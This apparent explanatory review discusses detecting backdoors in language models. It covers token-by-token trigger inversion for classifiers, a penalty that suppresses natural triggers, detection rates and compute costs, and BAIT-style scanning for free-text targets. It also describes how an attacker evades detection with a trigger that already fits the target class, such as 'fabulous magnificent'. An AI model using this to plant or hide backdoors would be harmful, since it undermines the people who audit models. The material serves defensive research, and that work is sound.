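A large language model can also work as a classifier. For example, the owner can give it a film review, ask for the sentiment, and accept only "positive" or "negative". The permitted answers are the labels, and the trigger is a word or phrase that the attacker adds to the text.

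A search for such a trigger cannot change the input in small steps, as a search on pictures can, because text consists of separate tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model may have 150,000 of them in its vocabulary. There are more than three quadrillion possible sequences of three tokens. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, therefore build the trigger one token at a time. In a later version of the method, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, do this separately for each label:

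1. Add each token in the vocabulary to clean texts from the other classes, and score how well it moves them to the candidate label.
2. Keep the N best tokens.
3. Extend each of these with every token in the vocabulary, try the possible orders, and again keep the N best sequences.
4. Repeat step 3 until a longer sequence no longer improves the score by a set amount.

If one pass through the vocabulary takes time T, and the longest sequence has J tokens, the whole scan takes about

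K × (T + N · T · (2 + 3 + … + J)).

The numbers in the inner brackets presumably count the places where a new token can go. With N = 20 and J = 3, each label takes as long as 101 passes through the vocabulary.

Li and colleagues scanned a small model with two labels on one Nvidia A100 processor, which took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours. They also tested a faster version, which replaces the tokens with the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. These numbers can change in small steps, so gradients work again. This version took 20 minutes, but it does not return a readable trigger.

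In the table below, only the times for two labels are measurements. The others assume that every search takes as long as in the two-label test.

| Labels | Per-label, fast version | Per-label, token version | Pairwise, fast version | Pairwise, token version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 minutes | 23 hours | 20 minutes | 23 hours |
| 7 | 70 minutes | 3.4 days | 7 hours | 20 days |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 1.3 years | 19 years | 1,330 years |

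A pairwise search could use fewer texts at each step, which would reduce the values in the last two columns. But a per-label search that uses a fixed number of texts from each class would slow down as the number of classes grows.

### Keeping ordinary words out of the trigger

Natural triggers are an even bigger problem in text than in pictures. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review pushes almost any model towards "positive", with or without a backdoor. Li and colleagues show this with a model whose backdoor trigger was "Tell me seriously". They ranked about 30,000 tokens by M, the average probability of the correct label minus the average probability of the target, so a low value means a successful trigger. Words such as "Effective" and "infectious" ranked highest, while "seriously" ranked 830th. The best three-token sequence scored −0.997 on a clean model and −0.999 on the backdoored one,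 so M alone cannot distinguish them.

Their remedy is class subspace orthogonalisation, which the earlier work on image classifiers introduced to suppress ordinary class features during the search. It uses the activations of a hidden layer, a list of numbers that the network computes for each text. The list defines a point in a space with many dimensions. Adding a candidate trigger to a negative review moves its point in some direction, and the method compares that direction with the one from the same review to an ordinary positive review.

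The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A word such as "magnificent" makes the review look more like an ordinary positive review, so its similarity is clearly positive. An implanted trigger changes the answer by another route, and its similarity is close to zero or even negative. The method averages the similarity over many pairs of reviews to get a penalty, C, and ranks candidates by

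J = M + λC,

where the lowest value is the best. This J is a score and has nothing to do with the length of the sequence above. With λ = 50, the figures for two of the tokens are:

| Token | M | C | M + 50C | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The penalty is similar to the feature comparison for pictures, but it steers the search away from natural triggers from the start instead of checking the trigger once the search is done.

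The largest label set in these experiments had seven question topics from Yahoo! Answers. Li and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models, in four groups of ten, and ten clean models, all with four billion parameters. The token version of the search detected 38 of the 40 backdoors and wrongly flagged one clean model. The fast version detected 35 and wrongly flagged two. Without the penalty, the token version identified the right target in none of the 40 backdoored models and flagged all ten clean ones.

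An attacker can weaken the method by choosing a trigger that already fits the target class. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", neither version detected any of the ten backdoored models. But such a trigger makes the backdoor less precise. Twenty other words of praise also changed the answer, with a median success rate of 42%.

Choosing the settings also adds to the computing time. To choose λ, Li and colleagues make ten clean variants of the suspect model and ten backdoored with a trigger of their own, then run the fast version on all 20. If each run takes 20 minutes, testing one value of λ takes almost seven hours.

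None of these experiments tests the case that requires a pairwise search, a label-to-label backdoor in a model with more than two labels. The attacks on the seven-label models were all-to-one. With two labels, all-to-one and label-to-label attacks are the same, because a backdoor that turns negative reviews into positive ones affects the only class other than the target. The 2025 experiment also used two-label models, five clean and five backdoored. Li and colleagues note that a simple change to the score would adapt it to a single pair of labels, but they report no test of this.

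### Free text has no list of labels

Most people use language models to write free text, where a backdoor can make the model produce any sentence the attacker chooses. A label-by-label search needs a list of labels, and no finite list covers texts of any length. Even a target of only five tokens has about 8 × 10²⁵ possibilities with a vocabulary of 150,000. There is no obvious list of source classes either, since requests to a chatbot do not come sorted into categories. Li and colleagues leave free text to future work in both of their papers.

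BAIT, a method from 2025, avoids the problem by searching for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how it works. BAIT assumes that a backdoored model has learned its target text so firmly that the first token is enough to make it produce the rest, even without the trigger. It therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to a range of clean prompts and checks how the model continues. For most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If the model gives a high probability to the same continuation whatever the prompt, BAIT treats that text as the attacker's target and flags the model.

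BAIT replaces an open-ended list of targets with one test for each token in the vocabulary. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models with six types of attack, and that it reached an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the other methods they tried.

Reese and colleagues describe another method that looks for memorised text. It measures how much the preceding words raise the probability the model assigns to a text, and searches for pairs of passages with an unusually strong link. In a 2024 TrojAI round on language models, it separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, with a cross-entropy of 0.28.

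These successes are hard to reconcile with the report's executive summary, which calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. The summary is more convincing for methods that reconstruct the trigger, because the trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which no search through short phrases would find. BAIT does not need to know what the trigger looks like, but it does need a fixed target text whose first token leads the model to generate the rest, whatever the prompt. A backdoor that works only on one kind of request, the closest thing in free text to a single source class, may not meet that condition.
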